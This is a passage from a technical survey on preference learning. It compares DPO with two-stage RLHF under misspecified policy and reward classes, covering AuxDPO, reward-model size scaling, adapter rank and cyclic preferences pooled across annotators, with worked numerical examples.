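Dividing by the reference probability, as DPO does, avoids a problem with inclusive learning, an older method in which the reward is the log-probability itself. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) analyse this method in *RLHF and IIA*. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% the other, and there are 10 equivalent messages of the first kind and 100 of the second. To match these choices, inclusive learning makes each message of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each of the second. The model then produces the preferred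 kind only 15 times in 115, or 13% of the time. If the reference policy produces the preferred kind 80% of the time, DPO with $\beta=1$ multiplies those odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5 and reaches 86%, however many messages of each kind there are. In Xu and colleagues' setting, DPO fails only when annotators choose among three or more responses at once.

### The policy class as a reward class

Choosing a policy class also chooses a reward class. Suppose the policy class consists of the KL-penalised optimum for each reward in any given set. According to *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), each policy's DPO loss then equals the ordinary comparison loss of its reward, so minimising either loss exactly leads to the same policy. Conversely, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a policy is the KL-penalised optimum for its own implicit reward, provided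 that it never produces a response the reference policy can't.

If the policy were unrestricted, this reward class would contain every reward and the approximation error would be zero. But a language model has too few parameters to represent every policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has $10^{15}$ possible three-token responses, and a model with 8 billion parameters can't set all their probabilities independently. The implicit rewards of a model with $d$ parameters form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions, in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and response.

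*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes how this restriction affects DPO. With unlimited data, DPO makes the same maximum-likelihood projection as fitting a linear score, but onto a curved surface. Both weight each pair by how often annotators compare it. If the surface contains $r^*$, up to a constant per prompt, DPO finds the policy that two-stage training aims for. Otherwise, the result depends on how often annotators compare each pair.

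### How the best response loses probability

Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with no prompt, three responses and one parameter. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it picks each response a third of the time. The normalising constant cancels in every gap between implied rewards, which leaves the following, where $t=\beta\theta$.

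| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of $t$ that fits the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minus second | −1 | $2t$ | −0.5 |
| First minus third | 1 | $t$ | 1 |
| Second minus third | 2 | $-t$ | −2 |

No single $t$ fits all three pairs. The policy class can put either the first or the second response on top, but it always keeps the third in the middle, although the third is really the worst. DPO has to compromise. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of comparisons between the first and second responses, and likewise for the other pairs. With unlimited data, DPO settles where

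$$2n_{12}\big[\sigma(-1)-\sigma(2t)\big] + n_{13}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(t)\big] = n_{23}\big[\sigma(2)-\sigma(-t)\big].$$

Suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of the first response with the third for every five comparisons of each other pair. The solution is then $t\approx0.40$. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and the probability of the second-best rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The policy ranks the first response above the second, although most annotators prefer the second when they compare the two directly.

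The mean true reward falls as well. For any $\theta$ it equals

$$2-\frac{1-e^{-\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}},$$

which is below the starting value of 2 whenever $\theta$ is positive. At $\theta=0.40$ it is 1.90. The loss relative to the start can never exceed 0.155 in this example, but training has also moved away from a policy that would have been much better than the start.

None of the usual explanations for the reversal applies here. The annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the expected loss. Coverage is good, because no policy can produce a response more than three times as often as the reference does. Gopalan and colleagues state the result for sufficiently large $\beta$, but in this example the implicit gaps are exactly linear in $\theta$, so the reversal happens at every $\beta$.

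This is the earlier problem of answers with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples, with the sign of every reward reversed. DPO therefore moves in the wrong direction when more than about 65% of comparisons are between the first and third responses, the same threshold as before. With equal counts, DPO gives $t\approx-0.43$, and at $\beta=1$ the mean reward rises to 2.17.

### Two-stage training from the same start

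Two-stage training, the usual RLHF procedure, fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it. If the first stage recovers $r^*$, the second can't lower the mean true reward. Leaving the policy unchanged gives the starting mean reward with no KL penalty, so the optimal policy's mean reward minus its penalty must be at least as high. This holds for any policy class that contains the reference policy, as long as the optimiser finds the optimum.

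To compare the two methods more closely, Gopalan and colleagues look at what happens near the reference policy. Let $\theta_0$ be its parameters and let $g(x,a)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ at $\theta_0$, which describes how each parameter changes the log-probability of a response. For small changes,

$$r_\theta(x,a) \approx \beta\, g(x,a)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This linear approximation replaces the curved surface with a flat one, and DPO then fits a reward that is linear in the features $g$. If the log-probabilities have curvature at most $L$, the approximation error is at most $\tfrac12\beta L\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. Producing a given reward gap requires a parameter change of order $1/\beta$, so the error is also of order $1/\beta$ and shrinks as $\beta$ grows.

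The two-stage objective simplifies in the same way. The expected reward becomes linear in $\theta-\theta_0$ and the KL penalty quadratic. Writing $G=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[gg^\top]$ for the Fisher information matrix, the maximum is at

$$\theta^* = \theta_0+\frac1\beta\,G^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g\,r^*\big],$$

with a pseudo-inverse if $G$ is singular. Gopalan and colleagues identify this as a natural policy gradient step, a standard update in reinforcement learning. It is also the formula for a least-squares regression of $r^*$ on $g$, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference policy. Both methods therefore project $r^*$ onto the same flat surface. Two-stage training weights responses by how often the reference policy produces them, and DPO weights pairs by how often annotators compare them. In the example $G=2/3$ and $\mathbb{E}[g\,r^*]=-1/3$,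 so two-stage training moves to $\theta=-0.5/\beta$ while DPO with lopsided counts moves to $+0.40/\beta$.

The two sets of weights agree if annotators compare pairs sampled independently from the reference policy. When reward gaps are small, DPO is nearly a least-squares fit to those gaps. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance of one draw, so DPO solves the same regression. Equal counts worked above because the reference policy was uniform. The difference between −0.43 and −0.5 comes from the sigmoid's curvature.

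Equal counts can lower the mean reward. If training starts instead at $\theta_0=2$ with $\beta=1$, the reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. DPO with equal counts lowers $\theta$ to 1.57, and the mean reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87, because most of the probability that leaves the first response goes to the third. With pairs sampled from that reference policy, DPO would raise $\theta$ to 2.43, close to the 2.44 that the two-stage formula gives. Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, in which case the counts need not match the policy being trained.

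### Auxiliary variables along the null space

Adding a function $u(x,a)$ to the true reward $r^*$ leaves the two-stage step unchanged whenever $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,u]=0$, because $u$ is then uncorrelated, under the reference policy, with any change the parameters can make. The functions that satisfy this condition form a null space. In the flat approximation, $r^*$ equals the implicit reward of the two-stage optimum plus some function from this null space.

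Gopalan and colleagues base their remedy, AuxDPO, on this fact. AuxDPO adds an auxiliary variable $u(x,a)$ to the implicit reward of each response and minimises the DPO loss over the policy parameters $\theta$ and $u$ together, subject to the null-space condition. Together, $\theta$ and $u$ can express any reward, so the fit is no longer misspecified. After training, AuxDPO discards $u$ and keeps the policy.

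In the example, the condition says that the first and second responses must have the same auxiliary value. The true rewards split as

$$(2,\,3,\,1) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (2.5,\,2.5,\,1),$$

where the first part is the implicit reward and the second part is $u$. The auxiliary variables let the third response sit wherever the data put it, and $\theta$ only has to fit the gap between the first two. AuxDPO therefore gives $\theta=-0.5/\beta$ whatever the counts, provided that the comparisons determine that gap. If annotators only ever compared the first response with the third, $u$ could absorb any part of the gap and the data wouldn't determine $\theta$.

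Gopalan and colleagues ran this example as a bandit experiment, where each choice is among fixed options and has no further consequences. They also tested the DPO variants IPO, which replaces the log loss with a squared loss, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to stop the preferred response from losing probability. Their numbers match $\beta=1$. They did not compute the last row, which is the exact two-stage optimum at that $\beta$ for a known reward.

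| Method | Counts (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | $\theta$ | Probability of best response | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | none | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| IPO and DPOP | 5, 5, 50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.97 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 |
| IPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.10 | 0.37 | 2.03 |
| AuxDPO | either | −0.50 | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| Two-stage optimum | known reward | −1.00 | 0.66 | 2.42 |

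### Tests on language models

For language models, Gopalan and colleagues used RewardBench v2, a benchmark of better and worse responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that they turned into pairs of one right and one wrong answer. They trained models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, either on 80% of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They counted a model as right about a pair if it gave the better response the higher probability.

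AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The differences were largest for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench v2. DPO changed their accuracy relative to the untrained model by +14.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, +14.1% for the 1-billion-parameter model and −8.2% for the smallest, while AuxDPO changed it by +32.4%, +43.3% and +18.4%, respectively. In the other nine combinations, AuxDPO led by between 6 and 11 percentage points. IPO did better than AuxDPO for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

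Ranking two given responses is easier than producing a good one, so the results on generated answers are more informative. Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

If DPO's problems come from a restricted policy class, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable parameters from 25% to 100%, and also tried training only the last block or only rank-4 adapters inside it. They report that AuxDPO was significantly better than DPO in the two settings with the fewest trainable parameters, as the theory predicts. But AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when every parameter was trainable.

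The null space may not explain these gains. The theory assumes many more combinations of prompt and response than parameters, which leaves many non-zero choices of $u$ that satisfy the null-space condition. In training, auxiliary variables exist only for responses in the data, and for large models the implementation imposes the condition one batch at a time. A batch of four comparisons contains eight responses, so eight auxiliary variables must satisfy 8 billion equations, one per model parameter. Unless the eight gradients are linearly dependent, the only exact solution is $u=0$, which reduces AuxDPO to plain DPO. To avoid this, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty and add a small bonus for non-zero $u$. The gains could then come from the slack that $u$ allows on individual pairs, for instance where a label is wrong. A control with auxiliary variables but no null-space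 penalty would help separate the two explanations.

The extra gradients also take memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, memory use on most of the GPUs rose from about 29 GiB with DPO to 82 GiB with AuxDPO.

### What the large-β analysis leaves open

In the April talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) presented a simple addition to DPO as enough to avoid these failures. The theorem in the later paper covers only sufficiently large $\beta$, for which the AuxDPO solution lies within a chosen tolerance of the two-stage optimum. How large $\beta$ must be depends on the size of the rewards and on the curvature of the model's log-probabilities, which nobody has measured for a large language model. Values of $\beta$ around 0.1 are common in DPO training, and Gopalan and colleagues don't list the value they used for their language models.

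In the three-response example, the approximation is already good at $\beta=10$, where AuxDPO gives $\theta=-0.050$ and the exact two-stage optimum is $-0.053$. At $\beta=1$, AuxDPO gives $-0.5$ and the optimum is $-1.0$, but the mean reward net of the KL penalty is only slightly lower for AuxDPO, at 2.12 compared with 2.15. When $\beta$ is large, all of these methods, including plain DPO, stay close to the reference policy, so a small distance between two solutions is informative only relative to $1/\beta$.

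The proof also has a gap. Going from bounded rewards to parameters that stay within order $1/\beta$ of their starting values requires every direction in parameter space to change the policy at some minimum rate, but a network with redundant parameters has directions that don't change it at all. Bounding the rewards also requires comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt, which a typical preference dataset lacks.

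The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many comparisons AuxDPO needs, given that it fits two extra variables for each one. In both the bandit and the language model experiments, Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with other direct methods but not with two-stage training. The claim that it achieves the performance of two-stage training therefore rests on the local analysis.

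Later work attributes the problem to the reference policy instead of the policy class. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the KL-penalised optimum's log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the reference policy disfavours the preferred response strongly enough, the optimum does too. They conclude that DPO and two-stage training optimise different objectives in that case, and they propose a constrained objective whose solution must favour the preferred response.

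That conclusion doesn't follow for an unrestricted policy with unlimited comparisons. Suppose the reference policy makes the preferred response 20 times less likely than the other, the true reward gap is 1 and $\beta=1$. DPO stops when its implicit reward gap reaches 1. By then it has multiplied the odds of the preferred response by 2.7, which still leaves it 7.4 times less likely than the other. The two-stage optimum is the same. Yang and colleagues have found a weakness that both methods share, and AuxDPO would share it too, since its target is the two-stage optimum.

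## A small reward model beside a large policy

In DPO, the policy supplies the reward, so the reward class can't be larger or smaller than the policy class. Two-stage training lets designers choose the two separately, and they often choose a much smaller reward model. In 2022, for example, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Shi, Zhou and colleagues cite this example in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) and ask when such a mismatch makes two-stage training better or worse than DPO. They judge a policy by its net value, which is its mean true reward minus the KL penalty.

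### Four combinations of reward class and policy class

Shi and colleagues first assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so that any difference between methods comes from the reward and policy classes. They also consider online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy and collects preferences on them.

Most of their proofs use three responses. The first two have a true reward of $r$, the third has 0, and the reference policy picks each a third of the time. As in Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reward class is too small, and every reward function in it scores the third response halfway between the first two, although the third is the worst. With $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the net values are as follows.

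| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Adequate | Too small | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Too small | Adequate | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Too small | Too small | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

A value of 0.67 means training has left the reference policy unchanged. The best policy in the small class reaches 0.89. Online DPO needs a slight initial imbalance between the first two responses to reach that value, because under perfect symmetry it would never change the policy.

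If both classes are adequate, all three methods reach the best policy and differ only in how they reach it. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable way of sampling pairs, the gradient of online DPO approximates the gradient of the net value. The approximation worsens as reward gaps grow.

If only the policy class is too small, two-stage training still learns $r^*$ and then picks the policy in the class with the highest net value, so no other method can beat it. In the example, this policy puts almost all the probability on one of the two good responses. DPO can't raise the first response above the third without pushing the second below the third by the same amount. The comparisons favour both good responses equally, so DPO stays at the reference policy.

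According to Shi and colleagues, online DPO can't close this gap. In their example, the rewards are 12, 12 and 0, $\beta=1$, and the implicit reward gap between the first two responses is limited to 4. Online DPO stays at the reference policy, with a net value of 8.0, while two-stage training reaches 9.9. In the table, however, online DPO does close the gap when $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Dividing all rewards and $\beta$ by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes annotators much less decisive. At a reward gap of 12, they prefer the better response 99.9994% of the time, and the sigmoid is so flat that a larger reward gap would hardly change the gradient. At a reward gap of 1, the gradient still varies with the size of the gap. Online DPO can therefore fail, but the failure depends on large reward gaps.

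When the reward class is too small but the policy class is not, DPO and online DPO do best. The best-fit reward in the example is constant, so the second stage of two-stage training has nothing to optimise. DPO recovers the best policy because an unrestricted policy can express any reward. Two-stage training would do equally well with a reward model as flexible as the policy.

### When both classes are too small

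If neither class is adequate but both can express exactly the same reward gaps, two-stage training and DPO learn the same reward and end at the same policy. Online DPO can do better because it changes the comparison distribution as it trains.

To show this, Shi and colleagues change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0, keeping $\beta=1$ and the limit of 4. Two-stage training and ordinary DPO settle at an implicit gap of about 1.5 between the first two responses, with a net value of 15.6. They stop there because raising the first response also pushes the second below the third, which contradicts the comparisons between those two. Online DPO trains on fewer of these comparisons as it makes the second response rarer, so it continues to the limit of 4 and reaches a net value of 20.3.

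When one class strictly contains the other, either method can produce the better policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward class has a single member, which wrongly ranks the third response above the second. DPO's implicit reward is constant and fits the comparisons better, but its policy has a net value of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the policy trained on the wrong reward. The wrong reward does better because it still moves probability towards one good response. In another example, a larger reward class leads to a worse policy. This proves that the order can reverse, but the difference of about 0.000005 is too small to suggest that the reversal matters.

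### Why a policy may need more capacity than a reward model

A language model writes one token at a time, so the best policy has to anticipate the reward of text that doesn't exist yet. Shi and colleagues write the probability it gives to the next token $y_t$ as proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens. If $y_t$ ends the response, $q^*(y_t)$ is simply the reward $r^*$ of the whole response. Otherwise

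$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\big],$$

where $s$ is the token that the reference policy writes next.

Suppose a response earns 1 if its ending is correct and 0 otherwise, with $\beta=1$. The reference policy ends correctly 90% of the time after opening A and 10% of the time after opening B. A reward model only has to check the ending, but the best policy must also multiply the reference policy's odds of choosing A over B by 2.2, because $q^*$ is 0.93 for A and 0.16 for B. To do this, it must represent how the reference policy would continue after each opening.

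Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. This would explain why developers get acceptable results with small reward models but can't make the policy too small. The argument is plausible, but it is about the functions to be learned, and no theorem connects it to the size of a neural network. A pretrained policy may already hold information about how its text is likely to continue, and judging a finished response can also be hard, for instance when it contains a long proof. In two-stage training, the policy still has to represent $q^*$, but a limited policy doesn't distort the reward.

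An earlier comparison reaches a similar conclusion by counting features. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study linear rewards with $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. When both classes are correct, and leaving aside the bias from the KL penalty, the regret bounds are of order

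$$\text{two-stage: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

With the recommended $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's bound becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. For $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons, 1,000 reward features and $d_P = 30{,}000$ policy features, the bound before constants is 0.10 for two-stage training and 0.55 for DPO. Two-stage training therefore has the better guarantee when the reward needs far fewer features than the policy.

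When the true reward is outside the linear class, Nika and colleagues add $2\varepsilon$ to the two-stage bound. For DPO, they add the smaller of $2\varepsilon$ and a term proportional to $\beta$, so DPO could avoid the approximation error if $\beta$ is lowered as data accumulate. This relies on their assumption that the policy class contains the KL-penalised optimum, as it does in the third row of the table. In the second row, the policy class does not contain it, and DPO loses a third of $r$ at every $\beta$, however many comparisons there are.

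The two-stage bound can fail too, since maximum likelihood lost more than $2\varepsilon$ in the earlier problem of answers with worked examples.

### Sparse rewards and the number of comparisons

With limited data, the two methods can differ even if both classes are correct and have the same number of parameters. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response consists of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the true reward is

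$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,w^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,e_1^\top\psi(a,b).$$

Each $\psi$ is a vector of $d$ features, $e_1$ is the unit vector for the first feature, and $w$ is sparse, with only $k$ non-zero entries. They choose the features so that $\psi(a,b)=\psi(b)+(v^\top\psi(a))\,e_1$ for a dense vector $v$. They also give both methods the correct weights for the second token.

The reward model then only has to learn $w$. A policy has to account for the second token's expected contribution when it chooses the first. If the reference policy picks the second token independently of the first, this contribution is $v^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant. The policy therefore has to learn $w+v$, which is not sparse.

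A penalty on the absolute size of the weights lets the reward model exploit the sparsity. The mean squared error in reward gaps over the recorded pairs is then

$$\text{reward learning: at most of order } \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least of order } \frac dn.$$

Ignoring constants, the first expression is smaller when $n<d^2/(k\log d)$. With 4,096 features, 10 of which matter, that is fewer than about 202,000 comparisons. At 20,000 comparisons the two expressions are 0.064 and 0.205, and at a million they are 0.009 and 0.004. DPO doesn't necessarily have the smaller error at a million, because a reward model fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood, without the penalty, also has an error of at most order $d/n$.

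The range is narrower for the policy's net value. Shi and colleagues show that the loss from two-stage training is at most of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$, while the loss from DPO is still at least of order $d/n$. In the same example, ignoring constants and factors for the geometry of the data, the two-stage bound is smaller than the DPO bound only below about 15,000 comparisons. The DPO bound also requires $n$ to be at least of order $d$.

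Shi and colleagues overstate their lower bound by claiming it for any method of estimating the DPO model. The bound treats $v$ as unknown, but $v$ can be calculated from the features $\psi(a,b)$, which is why the reward model doesn't have to learn it. A DPO learner could also calculate $v$ and penalise departures from it instead of from zero. One of Shi and colleagues' lemmas would then give the DPO learner the same rate as the reward model. Ordinary DPO doesn't do this, so it still has the disadvantage the result describes.

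The data in the construction are also unusual, since annotators compare only responses that repeat a token, such as $aa$ and $bb$. The theorem can't show whether people's preferences over real text are sparse in a language model's features, which is an empirical question.

### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, and used an existing GPT-2 Large reward model for harmlessness as $r^*$. They trained policies on 10,000 prompts, evaluated them on another 2,000, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

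In the experiments, freezing the first half of the policy's blocks made the policy class too small, and training only a new linear head and the last block of the reward model made the reward class too small. When the reward class was adequate, two-stage training skipped reward learning and used $r^*$ itself.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $r^*$ itself | All layers trained | Two-stage gains an advantage over online DPO as the reward scale rises from 0.4 to 4 |
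| $r^*$ itself | First half frozen | Two-stage beats DPO |
| Head and last block trained | All layers trained | DPO beats two-stage |
| Head and last block trained | First half frozen | Two-stage does worse |

The results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward class. The restricted reward model was trained on 9,000 comparisons, while DPO received exact preference probabilities calculated from $r^*$. The reward model's errors could therefore come from the frozen layers or from too little data. Training an unfrozen reward model on the same 9,000 comparisons would have helped distinguish these two causes.

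A second experiment compared a reward model with DPO's implicit reward after both were trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. When data were scarce, the reward model predicted preferences more accurately than the implicit reward. The sparse-reward theorem predicts this result, but the experiment didn't measure sparsity, and a linear head may be easier to train for other reasons.

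Shi and colleagues also point to larger studies, including the original DPO experiments, in which DPO beat two-stage training that used a weak reward model. They describe that reward model as weak partly because it was trained for only three passes over its data, which is a different problem from a reward class that is too small.

### Measurements by reward-model size

Researchers can't observe $r^*$ for human annotators, so studies of reward-model size often replace the annotators with a large reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in an influential 2023 study and called the large model the gold reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the 2023 study described the effect of reward-model size more cleanly than the effect of the amount of data.

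Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, updating every parameter. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt, and recorded the highest mean gold reward across the numbers of responses they tried. For all three sizes, this peak followed a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, the curve explained 99.2%, 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation, from the smallest model to the largest.

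The good fit suggests that more comparisons kept helping even the smallest model. But the curve flattens so much that going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons accounts for only about a tenth of the rise between 600 and 300,000. Approximation error could start to limit a small model in that range without visibly worsening the fit. The theory behind the curve doesn't include a reward class, since its upper bound applies to any way of using the comparisons.

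Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that making a reward model larger than the policy can help. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy by online DPO, using generative judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These judges are language models that read two stories and name the better one. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes, rated the resulting stories.

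| Judge parameters | Elo with direct verdicts | Elo with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1467 | below 1437 |
| 8 billion | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14 billion | 1630 | 1437 |

These ratings are averages over the five best checkpoints of each policy. When both judges gave direct verdicts, the 14-billion-parameter judge led the 4-billion one by 163 points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. Across all runs with direct verdicts, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. Among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, the largest was not the best.

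This is evidence against treating the token-level argument as a general case for small reward models. It reveals little about approximation error, however, because Raychev and colleagues trained every judge on the same set of about 21,800 pairs. The larger judges may have done better because they could express a better reward, or because pretraining let them learn the same reward from fewer examples. Accuracy on held-out pairs also didn't reliably predict which judge would train the better policy. In one series of checkpoints, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

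Benchmark results are mixed on whether larger reward models do better. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that some reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat models with 20 or 27 billion from the same developers. Its own reward models, which reason before giving a verdict, improved steadily as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. These comparisons measure overall performance after one training procedure, so they can't show how much the smaller models would have gained from more data.

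*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) varies both model size and the amount of data on PRISM, a dataset of preferences. Larger models generally predicted preferences better, but their accuracies converged with those of smaller models as the data grew. If approximation error were the small models' main problem, their disadvantage should have persisted. The convergence suggests that the small models instead needed more comparisons to learn much the same reward. It could also reflect a ceiling on accuracy, because no model can predict the random part of people's choices.

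A larger pretrained reward model may start with features that make the reward easier to learn, so its number of parameters is a poor measure of how much preference data it needs. This can reverse the simple trade-off in which small classes do best with little data, because that trade-off assumes that each extra parameter has to be estimated from the comparisons alone.

### Adapter rank and frozen layers

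Adapter rank gives a cleaner comparison than model size because the pretrained model stays the same. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) varied the adapter rank on a model that represents texts as vectors and was trained to make the distances between those vectors reflect preferences. Training used only 750 examples and 46 optimisation steps.

| Adapter rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
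|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean test accuracy | 67.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 67.1% | 63.8% |

The paper attributes the fall at high ranks to having more free parameters than the data could constrain. That fits the usual trade-off, and the small rise from rank 4 to 16 could reflect lower approximation error. But each figure comes from one random seed, so differences of about a point may be noise. Repeating the sweep with more data would show whether the best rank rises, as the trade-off predicts.

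*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) found that low-rank training did not lower scores on a related task, ranking products for shoppers. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model and identical data, adapters that changed about 1% of the parameters scored 78.3, 73.9 and 71.6 on three test sets, while the model with every parameter trained scored 77.7, 73.0 and 71.0. Either the adapters could represent the best ranking function, or the harm from the restriction was no larger than the benefit of estimating fewer parameters.

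Restricting the policy can hide differences between rewards. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained policies with three reward signals, two from single judges and one from a combination of judges. When every policy parameter was trainable, the mean scores on 1,000 test prompts were 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330. With rank-32 adapters, all three were 0.295. The policy class with adapters seems too small to benefit from a better reward, although the adapters may have needed more training than the fixed budget allowed.

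Neither these studies nor Shi and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers separates approximation error from lack of data. To separate them, an experiment would have to keep one reward class fixed and add comparisons until the error against a known gold reward stopped falling. The remaining error would estimate the approximation error, provided that training had found the best fit. Repeating this with more trainable layers, a higher adapter rank or a larger model would show how much each reduces approximation error. Aouad and colleagues already used a known gold reward and varied both model size and the amount of data, but they measured the reward of the selected responses instead of the error in reward gaps.

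## One reward for many annotators

Approximation error assumes that a true reward exists, but preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people. Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly with their own reward, the average of their choice probabilities may not have the Bradley-Terry form. In that case, no single reward function generated the data, so even a larger reward class can't contain a true reward.

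### A cycle with win rates of two thirds

Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses in the order $a, b, c$, a third in the order $b, c, a$ and a third in the order $c, a, b$. Two thirds of them prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. Odds of two to one correspond to a reward gap of $\log 2$, so a reward that matched all three rates would have to satisfy

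$$[r(a)-r(b)] + [r(b)-r(c)] + [r(c)-r(a)] = 3\log 2 \approx 2.08.$$

The left side is zero for every reward. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. Its excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, which more data or network capacity will not reduce.

Rates of exactly two thirds require annotators who always give the same answer to the same comparison, but Bradley-Terry annotators can produce rates as close to two thirds as we like. If each group's rewards for consecutively ranked responses differ by 5, the rates are 66.2%.

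### What the embedding discards and what no reward can reconcile

This example comes from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), which studies rewards computed from an embedding $\phi(x,y)$ of the prompt and response. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. Suppose the embeddings are $(1,0)$ for $a$, $(0,1)$ for $b$ and $(1,1)$ for $c$. A reward model that uses only the first coordinate can't distinguish $a$ from $c$. One that uses both coordinates can distinguish all three, but then it has to fit the whole cycle.

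Their main result splits the excess loss of any such reward into two parts. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled probability that annotators prefer one response of a pair, and let $q$ be the reward model's prediction. The excess loss is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$, as before. Now let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that look the same to the embedding. Inserting $\tilde p$ into the logarithms gives

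$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p) + \bar p\log\frac{\tilde p}{q} + (1-\bar p)\log\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-q}.$$

Both $\tilde p$ and $q$ take a single value across pairs that look the same. Averaging over those pairs therefore replaces $\bar p$ with $\tilde p$ in the last two terms, which turns them into another KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

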